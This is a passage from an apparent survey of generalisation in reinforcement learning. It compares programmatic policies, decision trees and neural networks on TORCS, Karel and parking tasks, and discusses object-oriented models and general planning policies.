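Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, instead obtained repetition by using a state machine as the policy. It consists of a few modes, an action for each mode, and conditions for switching between modes. Rajabpour and colleagues illustrate it with a car leaving a parking space between two other cars. In one mode, the car drives forward and steers left. When the distance to the car in front falls to 0.30, the policy switches to a mode that reverses and steers right. The two modes alternate until the car can clear the car in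 front, and then another mode straightens it. A tighter space requires more repetitions of the same cycle but no new modes.

Inala and colleagues report that their policies showed inductive generalisation, their term for succeeding on tasks however many repetitions they need, and that neural networks did not.

Searching for modes and conditions together is difficult, so the method splits the search between a teacher and a student. The teacher finds loop-free action sequences that earn a high reward. The student groups the steps of these sequences into modes and searches for conditions that explain the switches between them. The teacher then looks for new sequences that score well and stay close to what the student can already do, so it adapts to the limits of the program, as in PROPEL. In the parking task, the conditions can only compare a feature with a threshold, as in "distance to the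 front car is at most 0.30", or join such comparisons with "and" and "or".

### Decision trees as the simplest programs

A decision tree is a program made only of nested if statements. The best-known way to extract one from a neural network is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends it to several agents, gives a clear account of the procedure. In each round the current tree acts in the environment, the network labels every state with the action it would have taken, and the labelled states join a growing dataset. The algorithm then draws a sample from the dataset and fits a new tree to it. A state's chance of entering the sample is proportional to

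$$V(s) - \min_{a} Q(s, a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the value of the state if the network acts, and the second term is the value of the worst action. For the delivery robot, this difference is large when one of the four moves leads straight into the cart. The tree therefore uses more of its branches on states where a mistake is expensive. After the last round, VIPER keeps the best tree.

The weighting is supposed to give smaller trees, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes VIPER's trees as significantly smaller than those from unweighted imitation, though still larger than their performance requires. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found that trees of equal size trained with and without the weighting performed about equally well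 on Atari Pong.

INTERPRETER converts decision trees into Python programs that people can edit. It uses oblique trees, so a test can compare two features, for example "the ball is above the paddle". These comparisons proved essential on Atari games, where programs with 64 nodes matched or beat their neural teachers on six of eight games, while ordinary trees always fell far short. The programs failed to control two of the simulated walking robots.

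The Atari programs receive a list of objects and coordinates that another system reads from the game's memory, although Kohler and colleagues describe the program extraction as free of human priors. INTERPRETER also removes features that never change during training, such as ladder positions in the game Kangaroo. This makes the programs shorter, but they cannot detect when a modified game moves the ladders.

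Trees transferred poorly in the Karel experiments. VIPER's trees scored 0.69 in the small maze but 0.10 in the large maze, and 0.00 on the large staircase. Trivedi and colleagues attribute VIPER's weakness on repetitive tasks to its lack of loops. A tree selects each action from the current readings and keeps no record of its place in a repeated sequence.

### What people supplied in each case

| Method | Fixed by people | Found by the algorithm |
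|---|---|---|
| NDPS | 29 sensors, PID controllers, if-then-else grammar | Sensors used, conditions, coefficients |
| PROPEL | The same kinds of parts, and a working PID controller to start from | Conditions, targets, coefficients |
| LEAPS | Karel's perceptions and actions, control words, the generator of random programs | The whole program, including its loops |
| State machines | State features, the form of the switching conditions | Actions of the modes, switches, thresholds |
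| VIPER | State features | Tests, thresholds, actions |
| INTERPRETER | Object coordinates, comparisons of two features, maximum size | Tests, thresholds, actions |

In every row, people chose what the policy could observe and what kind of computation it could perform, and the transfer results mostly follow from the second choice. PID controllers carry over to a new track because holding an engine speed is useful on most tracks, and loops carry over to a longer staircase because it needs the same four moves. Neither test changed the goal. The TORCS grammar has no term for other cars, so a driving policy that had to overtake would need at least new sensors.

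### Reusing parts of programs across tasks

All of these methods produce a separate program for each task, although LEAPS reuses its map from one Karel task to the next. Trivedi and colleagues also tested transfer in the neural networks they compared with LEAPS. They trained the networks on the other Karel tasks and then fine-tuned them on the current one, but this generally brought no improvement over training from scratch.

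*Hierarchical Programmatic Option Framework* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses whole programs as options, which are small policies that run for several steps before something else takes over. The system, HIPO, searches the same kind of map as LEAPS for three or five programs suited to a task. It lowers a program's score if the program lies close to one already chosen, and it tests candidates in random sequences with the others so that the set works well together. A neural network then learns which program to run next.

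Lin and colleagues designed five Karel tasks that take more than 3,000 steps. HIPO had the best return on four of them, between 0.53 and 0.76, while LEAPS, which uses a single program, never exceeded 0.03 on those four. When they made two of the tasks up to 16 times longer without retraining the policies, HIPO lost less of its performance than LEAPS did. However, HIPO's policies are less readable than a single program, because a person can read each option but not the network that chooses among them. Lin and colleagues extract a state machine from the network after training, so that part of the policy is explained only post hoc.

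HIPO can reuse its map across Karel tasks, but it must search for options again for each task. For a hospital robot, somebody would have to write a new DSL, build a program executor that turns the DSL's words into sensor readings and movements, generate new random programs and train a new map. Language models that write policies directly in Python may avoid some of this work.

A different approach is to train one program on many versions of a task. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policy for Generalization within Task Domain*, used a grammar of nested if-then-else statements in which each branch computes an action as a weighted sum of the state's features. The conditions are recurrent neural networks, which have a memory. Training uses a form of meta-learning that repeatedly picks a version of the task, learns on it, and moves the shared parameters towards the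 result. The policy learned the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with one to four discs and then solved it with seven discs in 151 moves, close to the minimum of 127.

That result is less impressive given how the policy performed on smaller puzzles. It took 51 moves with three discs, where seven are enough, and 98 with five, where 31 are enough. A policy that had learned the puzzle's recursive rule would not waste so many moves on these easier cases.

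Wu and colleagues compared their programs with an ordinary neural network given the same meta-learning. On the largest version of each of seven tasks, a program without recurrent conditions needed fewer steps than the network on five tasks and more on two, including the Tower of Hanoi. Adding recurrent conditions helped on all seven. They did not test a meta-trained network with a similar memory, so part of the advantage of programs with recurrent conditions may come from the memory rather than the program structure.

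The memory also persists from one episode of a task to the next. If it builds up over several episodes of a test task, the result is not zero-shot in Kirk and colleagues' strict sense. The trained policy carries over to new numbers and positions of objects, but only if the underlying dynamics stay the same. A new domain needs a new encoding of the state and new training. Because the conditions are neural networks, a reader can see that the policy branches but not why it does.

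*DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) keeps the conditions readable and trains the whole program by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. Gradient descent needs quantities that change smoothly, whereas a program either has an if statement or does not. The usual solution is to train a weighted mixture of possible programs, in which the tests give probabilities instead of a yes or no, and then keep only the most probable program. This can reduce performance, because the discarded programs may have contributed to it. On a maze task for a simulated walking robot, the reward of an earlier method of this kind fell from 363 to −506 when the other programs were discarded, and further training raised it only to −224.

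DiPRL avoids the sudden loss by adding a penalty on the entropy $H$ of the mixture, which measures how widely the probability is spread over different programs. If the most probable program has probability $p_{\max}$, the share that the final choice throws away satisfies

$$1 - p_{\max} \le 1 - e^{-H} \le H$$

so an entropy of 0.01 means that at most 1% of the mixture disappears. The penalty adjusts itself during training, because too much pressure early on would settle on a poor program. On the maze task the final program earned 220.

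For cart-pole, the pole-balancing task, DiPRL found a policy with a single test:

```
if -0.16 - 0.31*position - 2.1*velocity
         - 6.6*angle - 2.3*angular_velocity > 0:
    left
else:
    right
```

It scores 500, the maximum. On a task that requires finding a key and opening a door, DiPRL scored 0.95 and VIPER 0.55, but VIPER did better on two of the classic control tasks. All of these scores come from the tasks the programs were trained on, and Hu and colleagues warn that a short program can still fail outside its training distribution. They leave a study of whether people understand the programs to future work.

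The grammar contains almost no task-specific knowledge, so applying it to a new domain requires only a list of numerical features and a list of actions. It also has no loops, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that on a task that needs them, DiPRL may settle on a program that is easy to read but not good enough.

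## Whether program policies generalise better than neural networks

The experiments with TORCS, Karel and the parking task invite a simple argument:

1. On new race tracks, larger grids and tighter parking spaces, programs kept working and neural networks failed.
2. The programs and the networks otherwise had equal chances.
3. Therefore the programs succeeded because they were programs.

The claim about equal chances is the weak point. Rajabpour and colleagues tested it in 2025 by training new networks for all three tasks, changing the reward in TORCS and both the inputs and the type of network in Karel. *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, a 2026 revision of this work by Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, attributes much of the reported gap to uncontrolled factors of this kind. OOD (out-of-distribution) test tasks are unlike those used in training.

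### Teaching the network to drive carefully

The TORCS programs drove more slowly than the network on the tracks where both had trained, and steered more gently. Over a race on CG-Speedway-1, Verma and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.13 in the program's steering commands and 0.60 in the network's. A slow, steady car is less likely to crash on an unfamiliar bend, whatever kind of policy drives it. Rajabpour and colleagues therefore suspected that the network crashed on new tracks because it had learned to drive too fast.

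To test this, they trained networks with less reward for speed. The reward at each step is

$$r = \beta V\cos\theta - |V\sin\theta| - V|d|$$

where $V$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ is the angle between the car and the track, and $d$ is the distance from the centre line, on a scale that reaches 1 at the edge of the track. The first term rewards progress along the track. The other two penalise pointing away from it and straying from the middle. The original experiments set the weight $\beta$ to 1.0, and Rajabpour and colleagues set it to 0.5.

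Every term contains $V$, so driving faster increases the reward only while $\beta\cos\theta$ is greater than $|\sin\theta| + |d|$. For a car that points straight along the road, a weight of 1.0 makes driving faster increase the reward anywhere on the road. With a weight of 0.5, it does so only in the middle half, and closer to the edge it reduces the reward. For a car on the centre line, the angle below which driving faster increases the reward falls from 45 to about 27 degrees.

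| Track | Program (NDPS) | Network, weight 1.0 | Network, weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 1:02 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| CG Track 2 | 1:41 | Crashed after 1,608 m | 1:48 (76% finished) |
| E-Road | 1:52 | Crashed after 1,902 m | 1:54 (69% finished) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:39 | 1:50 | 2:24 |
| Alpine 2 | 3:17 | Crashed after 1,688 m | 3:13 (100% finished) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:20 | Crashed after 3,232 m | 2:46 (100% finished) |

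The percentages refer only to networks that had learned their training track. With the lower weight, 13 of 30 training runs produced a network that could finish CG-Speedway-1, and 4 of 15 produced one that could finish Aalborg. All four Aalborg networks finished both new tracks, but the sample is small. If each had only an even chance of finishing a given track, all four would still finish it one time in 16.

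These results show that a neural network can transfer between the tracks. They are weaker evidence that the original reward kept the earlier networks from transferring. The crash distances in the table come from the networks that Verma and colleagues trained in 2018, and Rajabpour and colleagues' training code may differ from theirs in more than the weight. A video that Rajabpour and colleagues published with the 2026 version does show a network with the original reward crashing on E-Road, but that is a single example.

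Speed is probably only part of the explanation. The program lapped CG-Speedway-1 faster than the cautious networks, yet it finished both new tracks in all three runs. About a quarter of the networks failed on one of those tracks and a third on the other. On Aalborg, the cautious networks were faster than the program and still transferred.

Whether this refutes the argument's conclusion also depends on what "because" means. A grammar of PID controllers makes aggressive driving hard to express, and a car that drives less aggressively survives more bends. In that sense the program's form did cause the transfer, but it did so by discouraging aggressive driving, which a change of reward can also do. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that the programs would also crash on new tracks if the search could find faster programs, but they did not test this.

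Verma and colleagues also raced the cars with faulty sensors, blocking the readings of engine speed and track position with a probability of 50%. The program depends heavily on these two sensors, but it drove 1,976 metres on CG-Speedway-1 before crashing, compared with 21 metres for the network. This original result remains unchallenged because Rajabpour and colleagues did not repeat the test with the cautious networks.

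None of these experiments changed the car. Grooten (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, trained a single neural policy to race unseen vehicles in the game Gran Turismo 7 without explicit information about their properties, and reports reliable transfer. Changing the car changes the dynamics, which is harder than a new track in one respect, because the same steering command no longer has the same effect.

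### Fewer inputs and a simpler network in Karel

In Karel, the main confound was what the networks could observe. Trivedi and colleagues trained one network with the whole grid as input. Because that input had a fixed size, they had to retrain the network from scratch on grids of 100 by 100 cells, where it failed to learn the tasks. Its scores of 0.00 on the large staircase and the large maze therefore do not measure transfer. The researchers also tried a fully convolutional network, which accepts a grid of any size. Without retraining, its score fell from 1.00 to −0.20 on the staircase and from 0.97 to 0.01 in the maze.

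Their recurrent network also failed to transfer, even though it had the same perceptions as the programs, such as `frontIsClear`, so the inputs alone can't explain the failure. Rajabpour and colleagues kept the perceptions but replaced the recurrent network with a small fully connected one, which has no memory, and added the agent's last action to its input.

The last action matters because different moments can look the same to the agent. Suppose it is climbing a staircase with open space above. After moving up one cell, it perceives that the way is clear in front and on both sides, and it has to turn right towards the next step. After the turn, it perceives the same thing, but now it has to move. A policy that receives only these perceptions must choose the same action both times. A program can choose different actions because the line it has reached records what it has just done. Carvalho,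 Tjhia and Lelis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, treat this place in the program as the policy's internal state. Feeding the last action back to the network gives it a small part of the same memory.

Rajabpour and colleagues trained the new network on the same small grids as LEAPS and tested it unchanged on the large ones.

| Task | LEAPS, small | LEAPS, large | New network, small | New network, large |
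|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Add a marker to each existing one (TopOff) | 0.81 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Marker in each corner (FourCorner) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Collect a marker from every cell (Harvester) | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.04 |

Both kinds of policy failed on Harvester. The network's low score is partly due to the test, which stopped each episode after 10,000 steps. The large grid has 9,604 cells inside its outer wall, and an agent needs one action to enter a cell and another to pick up the marker, so even a perfect agent could collect only about half of the markers in time. The network's score of 0.04 is still far below what was possible.

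The TopOff result weakens the claim that programs generalised. On the small grid, the relevant row contained three markers on average, and LEAPS found a program that performs the topping-up behaviour three times. This shortcut fits the fall from 0.81 to 0.21 on a grid with a much longer row. Someone reading the program can spot the repetition, but writing the policy as a program did not prevent it.

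Trivedi and colleagues saw a similar failure when they limited the arrangements of markers available in training. Trained on only 5% of the arrangements, LEAPS still scored 0.67 on TopOff when tested on all of them, but on Harvester its score fell from 0.45 to 0.01. Decision trees scored 0.44 there.

The programs in the table may be worse than the Karel language allows, because LEAPS is not the best way to search for Karel programs. Carvalho and colleagues used hill climbing, one of the simplest search methods. It starts with a random program, replaces random parts of it to produce a set of neighbours, moves to a neighbour with a higher return and stops when there is none. Hill climbing needs no learned map of programs, yet it matched or beat LEAPS on every task they tried. The table is therefore not enough to conclude that networks beat programs in Karel.

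The new network also benefited from more than one change. Rajabpour and colleagues trained it on every possible pairing of starting position and goal in three of the tasks, and they tuned it extensively. The settings they list allow 216 combinations, and they report that the chosen combination and four others transferred perfectly on four of the five tasks. This suggests that success depended on careful tuning. Their experiment does not separate the effect of the last action from the effects of the simpler network and the tuning.

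### Parking, where the ranking depends on the measure

In the parking task, the gap between the two parked cars was 12.0 to 13.5 units in training and 11.0 to 12.0 in the test. Rajabpour and colleagues used Inala and colleagues' method to train 30 state machines. They also trained 15 neural networks, then ran each policy from 100 starting states.

| Measure | State machines | Networks |
|---|---|---|
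| Solved all 100 states, training gaps | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Solved all 100 states, tighter gaps | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |
| Average success, training gaps | 26% | 86% |
| Average success, tighter gaps | 16% | 18% |

The networks have a slightly higher average success rate, but two of the state machines solved every tighter case, so someone who needs a policy that always works would choose the state machines. The state machines also have a much smaller generalisation gap, 10 percentage points against 68 for the networks. But as Kirk and colleagues warn, the gap can be small because a policy did badly in training, which leaves its success rate little room to fall.

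The difference between two perfect state machines and no perfect networks could easily be luck. If networks also had a one-in-fifteen chance of learning a perfect policy, 15 runs would produce none about 36% of the time. *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* includes Parking among the tasks where networks can match or exceed programs. In the 2025 figures, networks do so on average success in the tighter gaps, but neither kind of policy is reliable.

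### The policy has to exist, and the search has to find it

The 2026 version replaces the comparison of programs and networks with two conditions. A representation allows generalisation if its policy space, the set of all policies it can express, includes one that generalises and the search algorithm can find that policy. Rajabpour and colleagues call the first condition expressivity and the second discoverability.

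A maze shows how they come apart. If every wall connects to the outer boundary and the corridors are one cell wide, an agent can reach the goal by always keeping a wall on its right:

```
while noMarkersPresent:
    if rightIsClear:
        turnRight
        move
    else:
        if frontIsClear:
            move
        else:
            turnLeft
```

The rule works in a maze of any size. The Karel language can express it, and so can a small network that receives the perceptions and the last action, but a decision tree that receives only the perceptions cannot. When the agent has just turned right at a corner, it sees a clear way ahead, a wall on its left and, on its right, the open cell it came from. It sees the same thing when it arrives at a side passage on its right. It should move in the first case and turn in the second, but the tree must choose the same action in both.

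| Policy | Can express the rule | Small maze | Large maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAPS program | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Decision tree, perceptions only (VIPER) | No | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Recurrent network, perceptions only | Yes | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Small network, perceptions and last action | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The recurrent network can store the fact that it has just turned, so it can represent the wall-following rule, but training found another policy that works only in small mazes. That policy also had a perfect training score, so the reward did not favour wall following. When several policies earn the same reward, the biases of the search method determine which one is chosen. For example, NDPS is designed to keep the driving program with fewer `if` statements when two programs have lap times within a second of each other.

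The two conditions explain past results better than they predict new ones. Discoverability can explain any failure after the fact if the only evidence that a policy was hard to find is that the search did not find it. Carvalho and colleagues partly address this by measuring the chance that hill climbing from a random start reaches a given return. Hill climbing was at least as likely to succeed when it searched the programs directly as when it searched the LEAPS map, and often much more likely, because on the map it tended to get stuck where every nearby change lowered the return. But this measures how easily a search finds a program with a high return in training, and such a program may still fail to transfer, as the maze shows.

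According to Rajabpour and colleagues, the DSLs in the earlier experiments express roughly the same kinds of policy as neural networks, and their own changes to reward and inputs helped training find the policies that generalise. If they are right, the old benchmarks could not have favoured programs by much. To show an advantage for programs, a task would have to require something that networks rarely learn.

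### A maze that calls for a queue

Rajabpour and colleagues propose SparseMaze for this purpose. Its corridors are two cells wide, so the agent does not always have a wall to follow, and it has to remember where it has been to find the shortest path. Programs can keep this record in a stack or a queue, data structures that neural networks struggle to learn.

The programs came from FunSearch, a system in which a language model repeatedly writes new versions of a Python function and builds on those that score best. After 21 rounds, it produced breadth-first search, a standard algorithm for shortest paths. The algorithm puts the starting cell in a queue, then repeatedly takes the cell at the front and adds its unvisited neighbours at the back until it reaches the goal. Nearer cells leave the queue before more distant ones, so the first path found to the goal is a shortest one. The program scored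 1.00 on mazes of both 20 by 20 and 100 by 100 cells, while a recurrent network averaged 0.09 and 0.11 over 30 training runs.

This comparison between programs and networks is much less fair than the Karel experiments. The FunSearch result comes from a single run. The instructions to the language model also explained how to read the positions of every wall and the goal, and the program uses both. But as Rajabpour and colleagues describe the task, the agent can sense only the cells around it. The observations were therefore unequal again, this time in the program's favour.

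The program needs the extra information to succeed. Breadth-first search often examines a cell on one side of the maze and then a cell on the other. A program with a complete map can do this in memory before the agent moves. An agent with only local sensors would have to walk back and forth between them. Rajabpour and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm assumes an agent can jump around the maze, and call the experiment a proof of concept.

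The network's failure is also hard to interpret, because it did not learn the small mazes. Its two scores are almost the same, so it had learned very little that could transfer. A fairer experiment would give the network the map as well, or restrict the program to local sensors. Iterative-deepening depth-first search, which Rajabpour and colleagues mention, might suit the restricted program. It explores one path at a time and uses a stack to find its way back.

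SparseMaze shows how much depends on the programming language. Karel's DSL has no variables, so a LEAPS program could not store a queue and therefore could not express breadth-first search. Python can express it, and a language model trained on a lot of code can probably write it already. If programs have an advantage on such tasks, it depends on a rich language and a well-informed search, both of which the TORCS and Karel programs lacked.

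### Sparse sensors as hand-made structure

People had already decided that the Karel agent should look only at neighbouring cells when they put `frontIsClear` into the DSL and left out the agent's coordinates. The network that transferred was given these observations, so it did not have to learn that restriction, and it did not use the DSL's loops and conditionals. Its success suggests that much of the transfer previously credited to programs came from the choice of observations. This is evidence against the special value of programs, but not against the value of hand-specified structure.

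There is a theoretical reason why a small vocabulary should help. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that must act on its history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far. If the agent acts optimally in every history it met in training, the return it can still lose is at most

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\, d(\mathcal{H}_{\text{unk}})$$

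where $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible value of a state and $d(\mathcal{H}_{\text{unk}})$ is the share of time, with later steps counting for less, that the agent spends in histories it has never met. In a larger task nearly every history is new, so this bound promises almost nothing. The agent needs an abstraction that treats many histories as the same situation. Because training is finite, only a finite set of abstract situations allows it to learn what to do in all of them.

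Mustakim and Lehnert use the example of the children's game of hot and cold on an endless grid. The agent never learns its position, only whether its last move took it closer to the goal. Eight abstract states, one for each direction of movement, are enough to reach the goal in nearly the shortest time, however far away it is. An agent that trains within three steps of the goal can therefore learn everything it needs for much longer journeys. They also prove a bound for such cases. Under this bound, merging situations reduces the error from limited experience but can add error if the merged situations require different actions.

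The same reasoning applies to the Karel network. It receives four yes-or-no facts: whether the way is clear in front, on the left and on the right, and whether a marker is present. Together with five possible last actions, these give at most 80 different inputs after the first step, on a grid of any size. Most of them can occur on a small grid. An 80-row table could also list the network's action for each input, which makes this network about as readable as a moderately large decision tree.

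The theory does not require a person to choose the abstraction. In TORCS, NDPS chose it automatically, starting with 29 sensors and finding an accelerator program that uses two. The cautious network kept all 29 and still transferred in most cases. Rajabpour and colleagues nevertheless consider it a strength of programs that they use few inputs, because a network tends to use every input it has, including those that match the right action only in training. In Karel, they prevented this by withholding inputs. Their tuning also included a penalty that pushes a network's weights towards zero, which is an automatic way to make it ignore inputs, but the best Karel settings did not use it.

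Mustakim and Lehnert's result applies when the agent starts somewhere different, which can make a task much longer, but the transitions, rewards and observations stay the same. It does not establish that four facts about neighbouring cells will be enough if the floor becomes slippery or the goal changes.

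## States described as objects and relations

The small network that transferred in Karel received facts such as whether the way in front of the agent was clear. Each fact describes a relation between the agent and a wall, and this relation is the same wherever in the grid the two meet. *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Diuk, Cohen and Littman, 2008) uses such relations to describe how an entire task works, in a model called an object-oriented MDP (OO-MDP).

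### A rule that holds at every wall

The designer of an OO-MDP first lists the classes of objects and the attributes of each class. The state consists of the attribute values of all the objects present. In Taxi, a standard test problem, a taxi on a grid must pick up a passenger at one marked place and drop them off at another. The classes are taxi, passenger, destination and wall. The first three have x and y coordinates, the passenger also has an attribute for whether they are in the taxi, and each wall has a position. The original 5-by-5 grid contains one taxi, one passenger, one destination and 26 walls.

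The designer also supplies relations, which are yes-or-no tests on pairs of objects. Taxi has five. `touch_N`, `touch_S`, `touch_E` and `touch_W` test whether the second object is directly north, south, east or west of the first, and `on` tests whether both are in the same cell. What an action does depends on a condition, which is a set of relations and attribute values that have to be true or false. For the action North, the rules are:

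```
if not touch_N(taxi, wall):   taxi.y increases by 1
if touch_N(taxi, wall):       nothing changes
```

For two objects $a$ and $b$, the relation is defined by

$$\text{touch}_N(a,b) \iff x_b = x_a \ \text{ and } \ y_b = y_a + 1$$

If the taxi and the wall both move three cells east, both sides of the first equation grow by three, so whether the relation holds doesn't change. The rule therefore can't depend on where the wall is in the grid. A larger grid has more cells and more walls, but the taxi still meets each wall in one of the same four ways. A model without objects has to treat each wall as a property of one cell and learn it separately.

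The rule assumes that walls always behave alike and that a step is always one cell long. A patch of ice would need its own class and rules.

### What it costs to learn the rules

People supply the classes and relations, and the agent learns the conditions and effects from experience. Diuk and colleagues' algorithm, DOORMAX, records each situation as seven digits, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The first four digits show whether a wall is to the north, south, east or west. The last three show whether the taxi is on the passenger's cell, whether it is on the destination, and whether the passenger is inside.

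Suppose the taxi is in the top row at x = 2, with a wall to its west and the passenger inside. The situation is 1001001. The taxi drives east and arrives at x = 3, so East may mean "add 1 to x" or "set x to 3". There is no wall to the west of the new cell, which makes the situation 1000001. The taxi drives east again and arrives at x = 4. Adding 1 explains both moves, while "set x to 3" and "set x to 4" contradict each other. The algorithm also compares the two situations and replaces the digit that differs with an asterisk:

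```
1001001  +  1000001  =  100*001
```

A wall to the west evidently doesn't affect driving east. Further moves will remove other irrelevant digits, until only the 0 for "no wall to the east" is left.

DOORMAX either predicts the result of an action or marks it as unknown. It treats an unknown result as leading to an imaginary state with the highest possible reward, which gives the agent a reason to try the action. Diuk and colleagues proved that, for one action, one attribute and one type of effect, the algorithm needs at most $nk + k + 1$ corrections, where $n$ is the number of digits and $k$ is the number of different effects. For driving east and the x coordinate, that is 7 + 1 + 1 = 9, regardless of the grid's size. The bound counts only moves that change something, and in the worst case the agent could first bump into walls in a very large number of different situations.

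The comparison algorithm, Factored-Rmax, explores in the same way but describes the state by variables: the taxi's two coordinates, whether the passenger is inside, and whether the taxi is at the passenger's destination. It also received a diagram of which variables affect which. Diuk and colleagues counted the steps each algorithm took to learn an optimal policy for six test situations and averaged the counts over 100 repetitions.

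| | 5 × 5 grid | 10 × 10 grid | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 500 | 7,200 | 14.4 times |
| Steps, Factored-Rmax | 1,676 | 19,866 | 11.85 times |
| Steps, DOORMAX | 529 | 821 | 1.55 times |

An algorithm that used no structure would have to try all six actions in every state, which would take at least 3,000 steps on the small grid and 43,200 on the large one. Factored-Rmax avoids some of these steps, but it has to learn the result of driving east separately for each cell, because walls make that result depend on both coordinates.

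The comparison has the same weakness as the early Karel experiments, because only DOORMAX could sense walls. Factored-Rmax might have done much better with the same four wall tests. The table also shows how many steps learning took on each grid, so it does not test zero-shot transfer. If the agent had carried over complete rules from the small grid, it would have needed no further steps to learn how the taxi moves.

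The agent would still have had to plan, because the rules predict what an action does and the agent must use them to compute the best action in each state of its current grid. DOORMAX took 14 milliseconds per step on the small grid and 294 on the large one, so it saved far more experience than computation. Because the agent chooses actions by planning, a person can read the rules of the environment but not a general rule for driving the taxi.

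Diuk and colleagues also applied DOORMAX to the first screen of Pitfall, an Atari game in which a man runs and jumps past holes and logs. A simple program identified the objects by colour. They had to add diagonal relations so that the rules could describe getting on and off ladders, and they combined joystick commands into seven actions such as `JumpRight`. The agent learned an optimal crossing after 494 actions. Because the game is deterministic and always starts the same way, the result shows that the method can work on a commercial game, but not that the rules would hold on the next screen.

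### Describing the world around one object

Relations between whole classes become ambiguous when a class has several members that can move. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes around a grid, a box moves east only if the cell beyond it is free. Suppose one box has a wall to its east and the agent pushes another box east across open floor. The statement "a box touches a wall to its east" is true because of the first box, so a rule that uses it as a condition wrongly predicts that the second box will not move.

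Marom and Rosman (2018), in *Zero-Shot Transfer with Deictic Object-Oriented Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by tying each relation to one reference object. "Deictic" is a linguist's term for words like "this" and "here", whose meaning depends on the situation. The condition for a push to the east becomes:

```
agent directly west of this box
no wall directly east of this box
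no box directly east of this box
```

The agent applies the same test to each box in turn, so the number of boxes no longer matters. A fully relational language could also express the rule, but the learning algorithm would have many more possible conditions to consider. Marom and Rosman proved that their restricted form keeps learning efficient.

The experiments tested whether the learned dynamics transfer zero-shot. The rules carried over to other numbers of passengers in Taxi and to a larger grid in Sokoban, with no training on that grid. NIPS (2018) published three reviews of the submitted draft. One reviewer called the Sokoban result impressive but objected that the draft did not show how well an agent plans with the transferred model, which matters because a larger Sokoban puzzle can be much harder to solve even for someone who knows exactly how boxes move. Another reviewer judged that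 OO-MDPs need far too much prior knowledge for real problems and fail badly when that knowledge is wrong. In the paper's experiments, the agent received the full state, the class of every object and the relations.

In the 2021 doctoral thesis *Leveraging prior knowledge for sample efficient reinforcement learning*, Marom also limits the claim, writing that for "certain domains" the learned dynamics transfer to all tasks in the domain. The thesis adds a separate transferable model of rewards, because a model of how boxes move doesn't specify where they should go.

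### Schema Networks and the trouble with new objects

*Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) learned similar rules for Breakout, the Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Each rule, or schema, predicts an attribute of an object from the attributes of nearby objects, for example that a brick will disappear when the ball touches it. The agent plans by reasoning backwards from a reward to the events that could cause it, and then to the actions that could cause those events.

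The tests altered the game after training, for example by moving the paddle or putting an obstacle in front of the bricks. Schema Networks transferred better to the variants than A3C, a standard deep reinforcement learning method, and learned faster. An obstacle changes the best way to play but not how the ball bounces, so this test suits an agent that keeps its rules and makes a new plan. However, the network received the objects and their attributes as input, so it did not have to find the ball in the image. The attributes also had to be binary. Pruthi, González and colleagues (2020) point out in *Structure Mapping for Transferability of Causal Models* that this makes the method computationally difficult when objects have many properties.

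Pruthi and colleagues studied a colour change that can break object-based rules even though the physics stays the same. Their agent collects green keys and then opens red locks on a grid. It trained on grids 5 to 75 cells wide and learned that the reward depends on the colour of the neighbouring object and on the number of keys left, a count the designers supplied. Swapping the two colours makes the agent's colour rules exactly wrong.

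The proposed solution is to run the old rules in the new environment and watch for wrong predictions. If touching a red object has the effect that touching a green one used to have, the agent groups it with the green objects from the old environment. The method is not zero-shot, because it needs some experience of the new environment. Pruthi and colleagues were still evaluating it in 2020. The designer could avoid the problem by recording "key" and "lock" as classes, but then the perception system has to recognise a red key as a key.

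An object of a new class is harder still to handle. According to *Plug and Play, Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a single transition model for the whole environment can handle any number of objects from familiar classes, but it needs complete retraining when a new class appears. Such a model could let the delivery robot handle nine parcels, but would need retraining if a lift were added.

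### General policies for planning problems

All of these agents transfer a model and make a new plan for each task. In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2023) asked whether reinforcement learning can instead produce a single policy that works for all instances of a planning domain, regardless of the number of objects or the goal.

In classical planning, a state is a list of true statements about objects, such as `on(A, B)` and `clear(A)` for a stack of blocks. Ståhlberg and colleagues add the goal to the same list using separate predicates, so `clear_goal(C)` means nothing should be on top of block C at the end. The policy can therefore take on a new goal without retraining, provided the existing predicates can express it.

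The policy is a graph neural network, which passes information between objects that appear in the same statement. Each object starts with a list of 64 zeros. In each of 30 rounds, a small network for each type of statement takes the lists of the objects involved as input and produces messages for those objects. The messages each object receives are then used to update its list. Since every `on` statement uses the same small network, the policy can take problems with different numbers of blocks, such as seven or seventeen. The possible actions also depend on the objects, since "put A on B" has no meaning in a problem without a block A. The network therefore chooses among the possible next states, which requires a known model of what each action does.

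Training used only small instances. The table shows selected results for the better of two training methods, when the policy took the most probable step and never revisited a state.

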